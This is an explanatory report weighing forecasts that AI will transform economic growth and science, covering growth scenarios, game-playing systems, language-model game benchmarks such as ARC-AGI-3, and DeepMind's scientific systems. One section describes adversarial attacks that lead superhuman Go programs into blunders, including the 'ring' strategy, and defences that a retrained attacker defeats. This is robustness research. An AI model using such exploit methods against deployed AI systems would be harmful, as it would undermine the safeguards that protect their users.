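# Evidence for claims that AI will bring broad economic and scientific transformation

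## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence for it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that would otherwise need human perception, judgement or reasoning. Most current AI comes from machine learning, which means adjusting a system to data or experience instead of writing its rules by hand. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the usual form, a neural network, in which layers of simple units transform numbers step by step, for example from the pixels of a photograph to the breed of the dog in it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that engineers train by repeatedly giving it text with the last word missing and adjusting it towards the right word.

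Many people who build or study AI predict that it will multiply the rate of economic growth, or squeeze decades of scientific progress into a few years. Some economists instead expect its effect on national income to be too small for a casual observer to notice.

### How economists measure output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has published research on AI and growth, explains the worldwide version, gross world product, as the number of people multiplied by their average income. Output can therefore rise because there are more people or because each person produces more. Living standards depend on how much each person produces, and economists track this with labour productivity, which is output per hour worked.

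Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. If a baker buys a second oven and makes more bread per hour, labour productivity rises, but the oven accounts for the gain. If the baker instead gets more loaves from the same hours and the same oven by reordering the morning's work, TFP rises. Forecasts about AI use labour productivity, TFP and GDP. A 1% rise in TFP usually raises GDP by somewhat more than 1%, because better methods tend to attract new investment.

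None of them measures wellbeing. Philip Trammell, an economist, thinks GDP and prosperity are so loosely linked that a person shown two random futures for 2046 should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. AI could matter a great deal to people while barely changing the national accounts.

### The claims, smallest first

In a May 2024 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that he expects AI to raise total factor productivity (TFP) by well under 1% in total over ten years. He gets this figure by multiplying the share of tasks that AI will take over by the average cost saving on each. He limits the forecast to a decade because, he argues, nobody can say with confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years, but most effects in the next ten must come from existing technology and improvements to it. How well that premise holds depends on how large the improvements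 turn out to be.

Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) would raise world GDP by 7% over a decade, or a little under 0.7% a year. Acemoglu, who quotes that figure as one of the more grounded predictions, also says the McKinsey Global Institute forecast an extra 3 to 4 percentage points of growth every year until 2040, which would be a far larger effect. But Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, group the Goldman Sachs and McKinsey forecasts together as similar in size, so the McKinsey figure needs some caution.

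In a paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues modelled three paths for the United States. GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. They match the lowest path to Acemoglu's estimate, the middle one to the forecasts of the banks and consultants, and the highest to the literature on AI-driven growth accelerations. On the highest path, annual GDP growth reaches 15% by 2030. They don't assign probabilities to the paths.

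The third path has had the most publicity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 that the American economy could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* pointed out that this figure is a scenario, not a prediction. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), a wire account of the speech, gives the gain as almost 50%, but that compares 2030 with today. In the model, the economy would have reached about $33.5 trillion anyway, and AI adds 32% to that.

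Others do predict growth of this kind, or close to it. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the remark. Moll and Imas interpret "economic doublings" as growth of 100% a year. Several of the boldest forecasters work for firms that sell AI, which gives them unusual knowledge and a stake in the answer.

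Leopold Aschenbrenner also wrote, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that economic growth could reach 30% a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". He reasons that AI systems will first automate AI research, then research in every other field, then physical work through robots. He acknowledges that regulation may require lawyers and doctors to be human, that people may want human nannies, and that such frictions would slow overall GDP growth.

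Growth of 10% a year or more is called explosive growth, although Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used the term only for worldwide growth above 30% a year. Rich countries usually grow by about 2% a year. Both sides find support in history, depending on how far back they look. Aschenbrenner reproduces estimates by the economist Robin Hanson in which the world economy took 230,000 years to double in the age of hunting, 860 years under farming, 58 years once science and commerce took hold in the eighteenth century, and 15 years in the industrial twentieth. Another jump would fit that pattern. But as Davidson acknowledges, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the past 150 years, a period that included electrification and the computer. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the arguments and put the odds of widespread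 automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, and have bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

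### What the growth rates add up to

An economy that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Moll and Imas recommend starting with how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate required. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year. A tenfold rise requires 16.6%, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they are now. Output doubles in about five years at 15% growth and in 35 years at 2%. Financial Express gives four and a half years for the 15% case, which is slightly too short.

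If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same level. If it stays at 2% for the first five of the 15 years, doubling by the end requires 6.1% in each of the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires nearly 25%.

The forecasts come in different units, so the table converts each one to the size of the economy after ten years, compared with an economy that grows 2% a year. It assumes that each growth rate starts immediately and holds for the decade, which none of the forecasters promises.

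| Forecast | Size after ten years, against 2% growth |
|---|---|
| TFP up by well under 1% over the decade | about 1% larger, counting the extra investment |
| World output up by 7% over the decade | 7% larger |
| Growth of 4–5% a year | 21–34% larger |
| Growth of 10–15% a year | 2.1–3.3 times as large |
| Growth of 30% a year | 11 times as large |
| Output doubles every year | 840 times as large |

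The 7% forecast sounds like a neighbour of the 10% one. It is much closer to Acemoglu's.

Another question is how long a boost lasts. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as their example of an invention that raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it. Once everyone has one, output per hour stays higher but growth drops back to its old rate. They contrast it with the dynamo, which led to a long run of further inventions, and the microscope, which improved research itself. In the first years of adoption, it may be very hard to tell these kinds of invention apart.

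### The claim about science

The best-known forecast for science is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He uses the term to mean roughly a data centre full of systems as able as the best human experts.

He estimates that about one major advance a year, typically a tool for measuring living things or intervening in them, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. He thinks that more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, for three reasons. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.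 Finally, successful projects were often small and poorly funded. He does not expect 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He is less worried about clinical trials. He argues that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, and that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

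These are an experienced biologist's judgements, not measurements, as Amodei says himself. He is also less confident about economic growth than about invention, because human constraints limit an economy more. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if current trends continue for another year or two. The compressed century of biology would then be due between 2032 and 2038, so its absence today is not evidence for or against the forecast. Clark made a broader and vaguer claim when he told the October meetings that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years.

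Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Unlike Amodei, they think human and organisational change sets the pace, and they give no growth figure. A bottleneck is a step that nobody has automated, which limits the gain from speeding up the others. Their example is the clinical trial, because AI may find candidate drugs faster but testing still takes years. They ask whether institutions can shorten the testing, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulation. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued, in an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that AI methods, the products people build on them and the adoption of those products move at three different speeds, and that the economic effects would take decades.

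### From a test score to national output

Most published results about AI are test scores, while the forecasts are about national income and the pace of science. An evidence ladder with five steps connects them: test scores, performance in real use, outcomes people care about, the output of an occupation or field, and national output or the pace of science.

A navigation app that predicts travel times very accurately on recorded journeys may not work as well in live traffic, where roads close and people ignore instructions. Even if it does, drivers who already know the town may not arrive sooner. If the app saves couriers ten minutes a day, their firm delivers more parcels only if they don't spend that time waiting at doors. And even a large gain in parcel delivery barely changes GDP, because delivery is a small part of the economy.

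An AI tool that does well in tests can fail badly in use. Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, sold a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor report in the Knight First Amendment Institute edition of their essay that it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

A result is evidence for one view over another only if the two views predict different results. New records on tests now do little to settle this dispute, since Moll and Imas, and Kapoor and colleagues, expect them just as Amodei does. National output would distinguish their views, but slowly. Korinek and colleagues observe that the muted labour-market data so far fit both a world in which AI's effects stay small and one at the very start of a huge change. In their model, almost all the divergence between the paths comes after 2027. Until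 then, results on the steps between test performance and national output are the most informative, because they can show whether a gain on one step carries over to the next.

Games and clinical tasks are good places to start checking because both have clear measures and long records. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, rating systems place human and computer players on a common scale, and programmers have written programs for draughts and chess since the 1950s. Medicine counts cancers found, complications and deaths, and its researchers have run randomised trials for decades. These trials assign people or clinicians by chance to use a tool or not. Hospitals that choose to buy an AI system may be richer or better staffed than those that do not, so their patients might do better even without it. When enough people take part, random assignment tends to even out such differences, and researchers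 can attribute the remaining gap in outcomes to the tool.

Games also matter because the advocates cite them. Aschenbrenner illustrates AI going beyond human understanding with move 37, an unexpected play by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Amodei's nearest equivalent is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He calls it a proof of principle, but adds that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

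## What did AI's victories in games show?

Between 2016 and 2019, AI systems reached or passed the level of leading professionals at Go, poker and two competitive video games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo and AlphaZero for board games and AlphaStar for StarCraft II. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, and the computer scientists Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus for poker. All of these systems used self-play, which means they trained on games against copies of themselves. Most also used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a training program adjusts it towards those that earn reward.

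### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero work

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. Chess programs coped with a similar problem by searching many moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with rules that experts wrote by hand. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, explains that nobody found such rules that worked for Go, so the knowledge had to come from machine learning.

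AlphaGo combines two neural networks with a search over possible sequences of moves. Given a board position, the policy network assigns each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win. The search uses the policy network to choose which moves to explore and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against itself, and those games became training data for the value network.

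In 2017, AlphaGo Zero trained without the human games and merged the two networks into one. AlphaZero applied almost the same program to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. One cycle of its training goes as follows.

The program starts from a position and runs the network on it. Suppose there are three sensible moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search then runs 800 simulations. In each one it follows a line of play down to a position it has not yet evaluated, asks the network for a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win), and adds that value to the running average of every move on the way there. At each step it picks the move with the highest score:

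Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found after that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose that after nine simulations, move A has been tried six times and averages 0.10, B has been tried three times and averages 0.30, and C has not been tried. With c set to 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.26 = 0.36, B scores 0.30 + 0.23 = 0.53, and C scores 0.30. The search tries B next, although the network gave A the highest probability. C's score rises with each simulation that tries another move, so the search will eventually try C too.

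After 800 simulations the totals might be 200 for A, 580 for B and 20 for C. The program chooses each move with probability proportional to its count, so it will probably play B. It repeats this process every turn, using the same network for both sides, until the game ends with a result of 1, 0 or −1 under the rules.

Training then moves the network's probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% towards the shares from the search, 25%, 72.5% and 2.5%. It also moves the value estimate towards the actual result. If the network gave the position a value of 0.2, which is a 60% chance of winning when there are no draws, and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training reduces it. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats millions of times.

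The loop improves play because searching ahead corrects some of the network's initial predictions. The network learns to predict immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better predictions. The network starts out random and both sides play nonsense, but the result of each game is still correct, which gives the network accurate data to learn from.

### The matches and their conditions

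AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 and won four of five games, with two hours of thinking time per player in each game. It ran on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move, after which the program played several poor moves.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Then, using only four chips, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero against its own earlier programs, not against people.

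AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, but DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the games, so the same work would have taken one chip about five years. The program played 44 million games in those nine hours. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would need about 240 lifetimes to play that many.

AlphaZero's first match was against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, and it won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest. Chess programmers objected that DeepMind had given Stockfish a fixed minute per move and little memory. In 2018 DeepMind published a longer match with three hours a side and better hardware for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6, while examining far fewer positions than Stockfish. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's first paper on the system, gives 80,000 positions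 a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero also beat the leading shogi program and slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go.

StarCraft II is harder in other ways, because players command armies in real time and cannot see most of the map. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games. DeepMind then trained a league of 12 agents against one another for 44 days, with 32 chips for each agent. Some agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. In an exhibition in January 2019, an early version won ten games out of ten against two professionals, but it could see everything in its units' range across the whole map at once. It lost another game in which it had to move a camera as people do. The final version used the camera and had a limit on how fast it could act. It played anonymously on the public European server and ranked above 99.8% of active players there.

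OpenAI Five trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Training used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, which would take a machine doing a million billion operations a second more than two years. In April 2019 the program beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's 117 characters, and OpenAI left out items that let one player control several units.

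The poker program Pluribus needed relatively little computing power. Brown and Sandholm computed its basic strategy by self-play in eight days on a single 64-core server, for an estimated $144 in cloud computing. It then played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit Texas hold'em against professionals who had each won at least $1 million at the game. It won about 5 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. The standard error was about 2.5, even after the researchers used a statistical method to remove much of the luck, so the result is convincing but not overwhelming. They also reset every player's chips after each hand, so the experiment did not test play with the changing chip counts of a tournament.

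These were real victories over strong opponents, but the developers had often narrowed the conditions. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls AlphaZero and Pluribus superhuman but describes AlphaStar only as rivalling top professionals, which seems the right distinction.

### Why games suited the method

Almost nothing that made self-play work in Go is available for the job of a letting agent, who finds tenants for landlords and deals with any later problems.

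Go's rules are fixed and fit on a page, and every legal move is known in advance. A letting agent works under housing law, which changes, and no list covers everything a tenant may ask for or a landlord may refuse. The Dota 2 project had a mild version of this problem, because the publisher kept updating the game during the ten months of training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes "surgery", a technique OpenAI's engineers developed to alter the network without restarting its training.

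The rules of Go also provide a perfect simulator. When AlphaZero considers a move, it can compute exactly what the board will look like afterwards. An agent considering an 8% rent increase cannot compute how the tenant will respond. Someone could build a simulated tenant, but a system trained against it would learn to handle the simulation, including its mistakes.

A finished game also has a clear winner, and the program that applies the rules serves as a verifier, an automatic check of whether a proposed answer is right or how good it is. Success in letting a property is harder to define. It might mean a high rent, a quick signature, a tenant who stays five years or one who doesn't sue. Those aims conflict, and some of the results arrive years later. OpenAI faced a smaller version of this problem in Dota 2, where a game takes about 45 minutes and the program would have learned very slowly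 from a reward given only at the end. Its engineers added small rewards during the game, for things such as collecting gold, and had to choose how large each should be.

The largest difference between Go and a job such as letting homes is how much practice is possible. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games against itself, and it could lose two million of them using nothing but electricity. A letting agent who handles a hundred lettings a year would take 49,000 years to get that much practice, and the early mistakes would affect real tenants.

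Some work comes closer to the conditions of a game because software can judge the results. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, and a test program can score computer code. DeepMind later used these methods in AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, respectively. Parts of ordinary jobs can also be checked this way. For example, software can check whether a letting agent's contract contains every clause the law requires. But success at Go through self-play is weak evidence that AI can do the rest of the agent's job, because self-play depends on conditions that are missing there.

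The wins did not put professional players out of work. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and engines have been far ahead of people for many years. Yet there were 1,899 chess grandmasters as of October 2026, according to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). Chess players are protected because audiences want to watch people compete. Most other work, such as reconciling invoices, has no audience and so lacks this protection.

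### How people beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a free Go program that uses AlphaZero's approach and plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, rewarding it only for beating a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though human amateurs could easily beat it.

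In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo surrounds some of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps estimating that it will win until it is too late to save the ring, and loses a huge group of stones. A competent human player would see the danger many moves earlier. The attack also worked without further training against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues also attacked versions of KataGo that had extra training against it, and the core weakness remained.

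A likely reason is that self-play teaches a program about the positions that it and its copies tend to reach. Neither side aims for a ring, so the network trains on few of them and never learns to evaluate them properly.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend Go programs against adversarial attacks: training on positions that show the attack, training attacker and defender in turn over several rounds, and replacing KataGo's neural network with a different kind, a vision transformer. They chose Go because it should be an easy case. The programs play far better than people in ordinary games, and because one side's gain is always the other's loss, a program need not become weaker to become more robust. The defences often stopped the original attack, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Beating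 one defended program took only 8% of the computing used for its defence, and the winning strategy was a slight variant of the old one.

This limits what we can learn from a win rate. A win rate measures play against the opponents in the sample, and KataGo's opponents were mostly copies of itself and people who played normally. KataGo is still superhuman in ordinary games against professionals, so the weakness doesn't matter to a Go student who wants a strong opponent. Such a weakness matters where other people have a reason to look for it, as they do with fraud checks or computer security. KataGo can also play brilliantly and still fail to see that a group of stones is surrounded. In people the first skill depends on the second, so KataGo's play is weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's would be.

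Success at one game is even weaker evidence of other abilities. AlphaZero's method was general, since the same design learned chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network that beat Stockfish could not play Go.

### Language models at chess and poker

A large language model is closer to a general player, since one model can attempt any game that can be described in text. For years these models played badly. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues tested a range of them in *LLM CHESS* (2025) and found that only OpenAI's o3 did better than the average player on chess.com, whose rating is 611. The site's best player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2,839.

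Ratings of this kind use the Elo system, which predicts scores from the gap between two players' ratings. A player rated d points higher should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points in their games, or about 76% for a gap of 200.

By October 2026 the models had improved a great deal. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against chess programs of various strengths and estimated its rating on the scale used by the website Lichess. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2,201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2,071. The median grandmaster is rated 2,730 and, by the rating formula, would take about 95% of the points against Gemini. Lichess and chess.com use different scales, so the improvement since 2025 can't be measured by subtracting one rating from the other, and 32 games give only a rough estimate. Both models are a generation behind the current ones.

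The researchers then built a small model of their own, QUEEN, that reaches a rating of 2,697 and explains its moves in words. It joins a language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a chess network from Leela Chess Zero, an open project that grew out of AlphaZero's method. When they removed the chess network from an early version, its rating fell from 1,782 to 514, the same as a rival model that lost all its games. In this case the chess skill came from the specialist network, not the language model. QUEEN writes fluently, but a judging model gave it lower marks than GPT-5.6 Sol for using chess concepts correctly.

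Even for a single model, strength at one game is a poor predictor of strength at another. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a tournament on Kaggle, a competition site that Google owns, for leading models available in February 2026. In chess, each pair played 40 games. The models received the position and past moves as text, but no list of legal moves. A model lost if it gave four unusable answers in a row. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first. Most models played competently in the opening but badly later, when the weaker ones also began to propose illegal moves.

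The models ranked differently at two-player poker than at chess. Each played about 180,000 hands, and the organisers dealt the same cards twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won about 47 big blinds per 100 hands, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15 and finished eighth of ten. Claude Opus 4.5, which was near the bottom at chess, won 18. GPT-5.2's win rate was about ten times that of Pluribus, but its opponents were other language models, some of them very bad at poker, whereas Pluribus played professionals.

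### Long video games and games without instructions

Long video games test whether a model can pursue a goal over many thousands of steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 2025, but its first attempt took about 800 hours, and an independent developer had built software to help it read the map. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had completed Pokémon FireRed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Finishing is easier than playing well, since Pokémon is forgiving of mistakes and the internet is full of guides to it.

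ARC-AGI-3 is meant to remove that advantage. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general reasoning, released it in March 2026 as a set of 135 small puzzle games that the models have not seen before. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but must work out the rules and the goal by trying things (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

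ARC-AGI-3 gives higher scores to systems that use fewer actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best player sets the standard. A system's score on a level is that player's number of actions divided by the system's, squared, with a maximum of 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

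People solved all the games in ARC-AGI-3, while the best model at its launch scored 0.37%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra wrote out each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

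Part of the rise, though not all of it, comes from how the testers connect the model to the game. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, the software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses old material instead of dropping it. The table gives each model's best official score and its score on the standard set-up. The standard scores for the three newest models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's December results.

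| Model | Best set-up | Standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |

OpenAI had complained about this in July. With OpenAI's own settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared with 30.2% for Opus 5. The two figures probably come from different games. The 30.2% comes from games that the foundation keeps semi-private, while the 38.3% is about three times the 13.3% that Zeng and colleagues report for Sol on the public games in the standard set-up, which matches the threefold figure in OpenAI's title. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepted general settings that any customer can use but ruled out software that contains knowledge of the test. That seems a fair place to draw the line, since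 a person who had to forget their reasoning after every action would also do badly.

The Decoder reports a Duke University experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with the help of software hand-built for that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Developers may also have trained their models on puzzles of the same type. Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared its result with one from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than the older model on another that combined rules in a less usual way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though the Witness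 results cannot confirm how Anthropic trained the model.

Even so, ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of general ability than AlphaGo's wins were. The same models that write code and answer medical questions learned dozens of new games without millions of practice runs. ARC-AGI-3 also measures a different ability from earlier tests. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, has 96.5% on the original ARC puzzles, which are not interactive, and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. But the new games share several features that made Go tractable. Their rules stay the same within a game, each move gets an immediate response, mistakes lose only points, and people have already solved every game. The foundation plans a successor for early 2027, which Faisal reports will set tasks that need new ideas.

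## Did the methods that won games go on to solve scientific problems?

When DeepMind introduced AlphaGo in January 2016, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, hoped that the same methods would one day help with climate modelling and the study of complex diseases. The company has since built several systems for mathematics and science. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof use nearly all of the methods that won at Go and chess. AlphaEvolve uses some of them, and AlphaFold, the best known of these systems, uses hardly any.

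### Mathematics as a game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example when they run neural networks. The schoolbook method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Using one fewer multiplication matters because each entry can itself be a large block of numbers, and multiplying two blocks takes far more work than adding them. Methods like Strassen's need fewer multiplications because they add first. For example, ac + ad + bc + bd takes four multiplications, but the equivalent (a + b)(c + d) takes one.

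AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications by playing a one-player game. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products go into each entry of the answer. For 4-by-4 matrices it has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. On each move, the program chooses three lists of 16 numbers, u, v and w, that describe one multiplication. The list u sets how much of each entry of the first matrix to add up, v does the same for the second matrix, and w sets where the product goes. The program then subtracts u(i) × v(j) × w(k) from each cell (i, j, k). The game ends when every cell is zero, and each move loses a point, so the best play uses the fewest multiplications. A grid of zeros proves that the method works for all matrices of that size.

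As in AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and a tree search looks ahead. A turn can have more than a trillion legal moves, so the network proposes a sample instead of rating them all. DeepMind also made practice positions with known solutions by picking random moves and adding up their effects.

Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor, which used a method developed for games, found a way to do it with 47, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. With ordinary numbers, it cut the best known count for multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one from 80 to 76. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used a different method to beat another of its records, multiplying 5-by-5 matrices in the 0-and-1 arithmetic with 95 multiplications instead of 96.

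Proving a theorem can also be a game. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and its chief architect, Leo de Moura, titled a slide in his 2026 talk *Lean* "Theorem Proving Is a Game". The position is the list of statements still to prove, a move is one step of reasoning, and the player wins when the list is empty. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes a language model that searched for Lean proofs of school competition problems. OpenAI retrained the model on each new proof it found, which let it solve harder problems.

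DeepMind's AlphaProof added AlphaZero's search and much more practice. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove each one. Mistranslated problems were still useful practice because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them too. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A companion system solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

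### AlphaEvolve and AlphaFold

AlphaTensor could play only the game its designers had built for it. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on any problem for which a person can write a program that scores the answers. Google's language model Gemini reads some of the best programs found so far and proposes changes to their code. Software runs and scores each new version. A database keeps the high scorers and a varied selection of others for use in later requests to Gemini. This process improves the programs without changing Gemini.

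One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to find how many equal spheres can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows, but AlphaEvolve improved the best known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593. A short program can check the new arrangement by computing the distances between the spheres. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. At Google, it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered about 0.7% of the computing power in the company's data centres.

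AlphaFold 2 learned differently, by training on protein shapes that biologists had measured in laboratories. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Over about 50 years, biologists had collected around 170,000 of these shapes in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. For a new protein, AlphaFold 2 collects related chains from other species. If two positions in the chain touch, a change at one often comes with a change at the other, so pairs that change together are clues to the shape. The network uses these clues to predict the position of each atom.

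The main test was CASP, a competition to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team. That was a huge advance on a problem biologists had worked on for decades, and it owed almost nothing to self-play. DeepMind did retrain the network on some of its own most confident predictions, but the first network had to learn from real measurements because no simulator could fold proteins accurately and quickly enough to replace those measurements.

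AlphaFold also has no automatic way to check its prediction for a protein whose structure nobody has measured. Its confidence estimates for each part of a structure are useful but sometimes wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data in a 2024 paper in *Nature Methods*. Many matched closely, but some of the very confident ones did not, so biologists who need to be sure still have to do the experiment.

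### The mathematics of 2026

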